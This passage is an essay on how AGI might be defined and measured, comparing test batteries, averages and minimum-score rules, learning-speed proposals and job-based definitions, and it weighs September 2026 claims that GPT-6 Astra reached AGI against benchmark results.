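The bet's standard is much higher than any ordinary person could meet. Marcus and Brundage place four tasks at the level of ordinary adults, two at the level of experts and four at the limits of human ability. A system that did the easier six would still need two of the hardest four, such as an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery. Success would be strong evidence of broad ability, but a system that failed might still match an ordinary adult.

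### Matching a person and matching people at everything

If ten abilities are independent, the chance that someone is above the median on all of them is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. But people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly high for people, then 1 person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

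| Standard | Share of people who meet it, independent abilities | Share of people who meet it, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the median for the average of all ten | 50% | 50% |
| Above the median on at least eight | 5.5% | 27% |
| Above the median on all ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| At the 99th percentile or higher on all ten | 1 in $10^{20}$ | About 1 in 100,000 |

Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten abilities matches at least half of the people in the sample. That is true for each ability separately, but it isn't the same half each time. If every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would still be worse than 10 out of 11 people on at least one ability.

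Their highest example is a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, which they say could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range. They don't call this the minimum for human-level intelligence, and it would be a strange one, since hardly any person could meet it. They recommend further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from such a profile.

A better minimum would reflect how uneven people are. A typical person's weakest of ten abilities is at about the 7th percentile if the abilities are independent, and about the 14th if the correlation between them is 0.5. A definition based on a typical person could therefore require a system to score above the median overall and above roughly the 10th percentile on every ability. Many people would meet that standard, but a system that completely lacked one of the abilities wouldn't.

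### What an average can hide

*A Definition of AGI* gives each ability a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new information and keep it. The paper's project page gives scores for only these two models, both far behind today's best.

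The table compares their averages and minimums with those of two imaginary systems.

| System | Average | Lowest ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% |
| Perfect, but can't store new memories | 90% | 0% |
| Scores 80% on every ability | 80% | 80% |

Averaging the scores ranks the system without memory above the one that scores 80% on everything, even though the system without memory would have to relearn its job every day. Using the lowest score instead reveals the missing memory, but shows none of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A useful report would include the separate scores as well as any total.

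The two rules give the same result at the definition's own threshold. A system counts as an AGI only if it scores 100%, which requires full marks on every ability, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a missing ability. But this makes the threshold very strict. If a well-educated adult had a 95% chance of meeting the standard for each of the 47 narrower abilities, independently, only about 9% of well-educated adults would meet the standard for all 47.

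The exam in the Metaculus question combines the two rules by requiring the system to average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. AGI definitions could apply the same combination to whole abilities, with a minimum score low enough for ordinary people to reach.

### Why use a battery at all?

A battery gives people who disagree about AGI something to check. *A Definition of AGI* specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed dataset, so anyone can test a system by hand and replace old questions when better ones appear. Publishing the kinds of task but keeping the questions private would let critics examine the definition and would not give developers the answers.

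A battery can also be neutral about mechanism. Burnell and colleagues assess what a system can do regardless of how it works, so a critic can't reject a result just because the machine isn't built like a brain. They also test the whole system, including its tools and harness, because companies often don't disclose how the parts work and may not be able to separate them. They acknowledge that this is like saying a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

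*A Definition of AGI* is less neutral, because it tries to test whether a system has each underlying ability or is compensating for its absence. A system that can't store memories could compensate by rereading a transcript of everything it has done. Under Burnell and colleagues' approach, the software that supplies the transcript is part of the system, so its contribution counts toward the score. The two approaches could therefore give the same system very different memory scores, just as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended on how much its harness preserved.

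A drawback of this neutrality is that a system can pass without the kind of world model that a tester might infer from a person's success. Categories of human ability may also fit machines poorly. Hou and colleagues found that grouping tasks by the human ability they measure did little to predict language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues accept that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI may have abilities people lack. They present their ten categories as a starting point.

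### Should speed of learning replace generality?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would drop the goal of generality. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people are specialists who seem general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but cheap programs beat him easily. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore reject any definition that treats human breadth as general, including the one in *A Definition of AGI*.

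Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that an earlier version of this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points are correct, but a battery doesn't depend on either, because a definition could say "as broad as people" instead of "general" and require the same tests.

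The more serious objection is that the list of possible skills is endless, so testing them one by one would never finish. Goldfeder and colleagues would instead measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. Their goal is an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful things people can't do.

Systems can rank differently on their first attempt at a task than they do after practice. Suppose one system succeeds on 60% of unfamiliar tasks at the first attempt and 65% after ten practice attempts, while another improves from 30% to 95%. A zero-shot battery would rank the first system higher, but most employers would prefer the second. People starting a new job are usually more like the second system, which learns faster.

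However, measuring how fast a system learns still requires a battery. A tester has to choose which tasks the system will learn, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. The tasks also have to be unseen, because a system that has already practised one will seem to learn it instantly. And checking that a system can learn to beat people at *any* human task is at least as hard as checking that it can already match them. The best response to their objection is to keep the battery and record a learning curve on each task, starting with the zero-shot attempt.

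Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that limited resources favour specialists, so people should use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. That may be good advice about what to build, but it doesn't show that a system that did both slightly less well than two specialists would lack general intelligence.

### Paid work and open-ended tests

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition is closer to what businesses and workers care about than a test of memory for word lists. But Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and she asked why it should define general intelligence.

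Ng defends a test based on work because the public expects computers that are as intelligent as people to be able to do a job that an employer might hire a person to do. Ng also thinks it would be healthy if every current system failed, since exaggerated claims lead students to avoid certain subjects and executives to invest in the wrong projects. These harms are a reason to publish failures, but not to make the test harder.

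Open-ended tasks reveal weaknesses that questions with fixed answers can miss. A great novel has no answer key, so a developer can't train a model to write one by automatically checking millions of attempts. But judges may disagree about whether a book deserves a Pulitzer. The bet gives its judges months to decide and lets them consult anyone they like, which is sensible for ten tasks but would take a lot of judges' time for hundreds. A large battery could consist mostly of checkable tasks and use judges only for a small random sample of open-ended ones.

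### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. A few days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", a belief that benefits both Nvidia and OpenAI.

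TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. Fortune (2026) covered the first, in March, and reported that some computer scientists avoid the term "AGI" because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable. Goldfeder and colleagues cite two even earlier declarations of AGI, a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig and an early 2026 article in *Nature*. All these claims came before Astra, so they must rest on a lower standard than one only Astra could meet.

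The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, examined the September claims a week after Astra's release in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The paper points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, and finds no generally accepted test for AGI. It also reports that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed abilities.

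The table shows some of the main results, apart from ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | What it covers | Result for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks for AI agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work in a command-line terminal | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert-level questions | 57.2% |
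| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 41.4% |
| Imitation Game | Conversation that passes for human | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't explain | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Film, books, games, law, code, science | No known success on any task |

These results show that Astra is extremely good at mathematics and can do a wide range of work on a computer. In OpenAI's simulations of response times, Astra needed about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed 75 and scored lower. But these percentages alone can't show that Astra matches people, because they don't include human scores on the same tasks. A score of 41.4% could be better or worse than a typical office worker's.

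An older model provides good evidence on the Imitation Game, Alan Turing's test of conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was told to adopt a persona. Astra would probably do at least as well, but a five-minute test is much easier than the two-hour test in the Metaculus question.

The entry for the ten tasks comes from *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus wrote on the day of Astra's release that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. That may partly reflect a lack of formal attempts, since the bet doesn't end until December 2027. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is real progress towards learning new video games, for example, but the bet requires a system to learn almost any new game, including those with complicated scenes and fast action.

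The AGI Society also warns against combining achievements from different systems. Around the time of the claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model, more capable than Astra, produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but only the translation is evidence of what Astra can do.

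TNW adds that OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch. This is a good reason to have an independent organisation run the tests, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.

### How the claims fare under the definitions

Astra very probably meets the lowest standards on the 2022 list, such as matching people on two benchmarks. The evidence from September didn't show that it met any of the more demanding ones. *A Definition of AGI* has no published score for Astra, and the AGI Society's summary of its evaluations includes no category for long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. No profile compared Astra with a representative sample of adults on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' abilities.

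Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he is sure there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but one such failure would only disprove the claim that Astra matches people at everything. Astra could still match a typical person overall. Johnson's objections are harder to answer, because she asks which people Astra is supposed to be smarter than, at what, and with which tools. Brockman and Huang don't answer any of these questions in their statements.

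Some people who accept the claims use a much weaker definition. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* counts a system as "competent AGI" if it can work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over several days and recognise gaps in its knowledge. That describes a very useful assistant, but a system limited to one domain isn't general in any of the senses above. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but had also suggested that it was "sort of" here or at least close.

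### A working battery

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, an example of a large test battery. It gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, ahead of GPT-6 Astra on 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 55.

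The index is meant to measure progress, not to define AGI. Because it is an average, high scores in some areas can hide failure in another. A system that scored zero on coding and perfectly on everything else would get 75, well above the leading systems. The index also covers only work done on a computer, so being unable to handle physical objects doesn't lower a system's score.

The index also has to change to stay useful. The new version adds two benchmarks, upgrades three and removes three. If AGI were defined as "90 or more on this index", the meaning of that definition would therefore change with each version, even if the number stayed the same. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale. A definition of AGI would need something similar, with people taking each new version of the battery so that the human standard stays the same when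 the tasks change.
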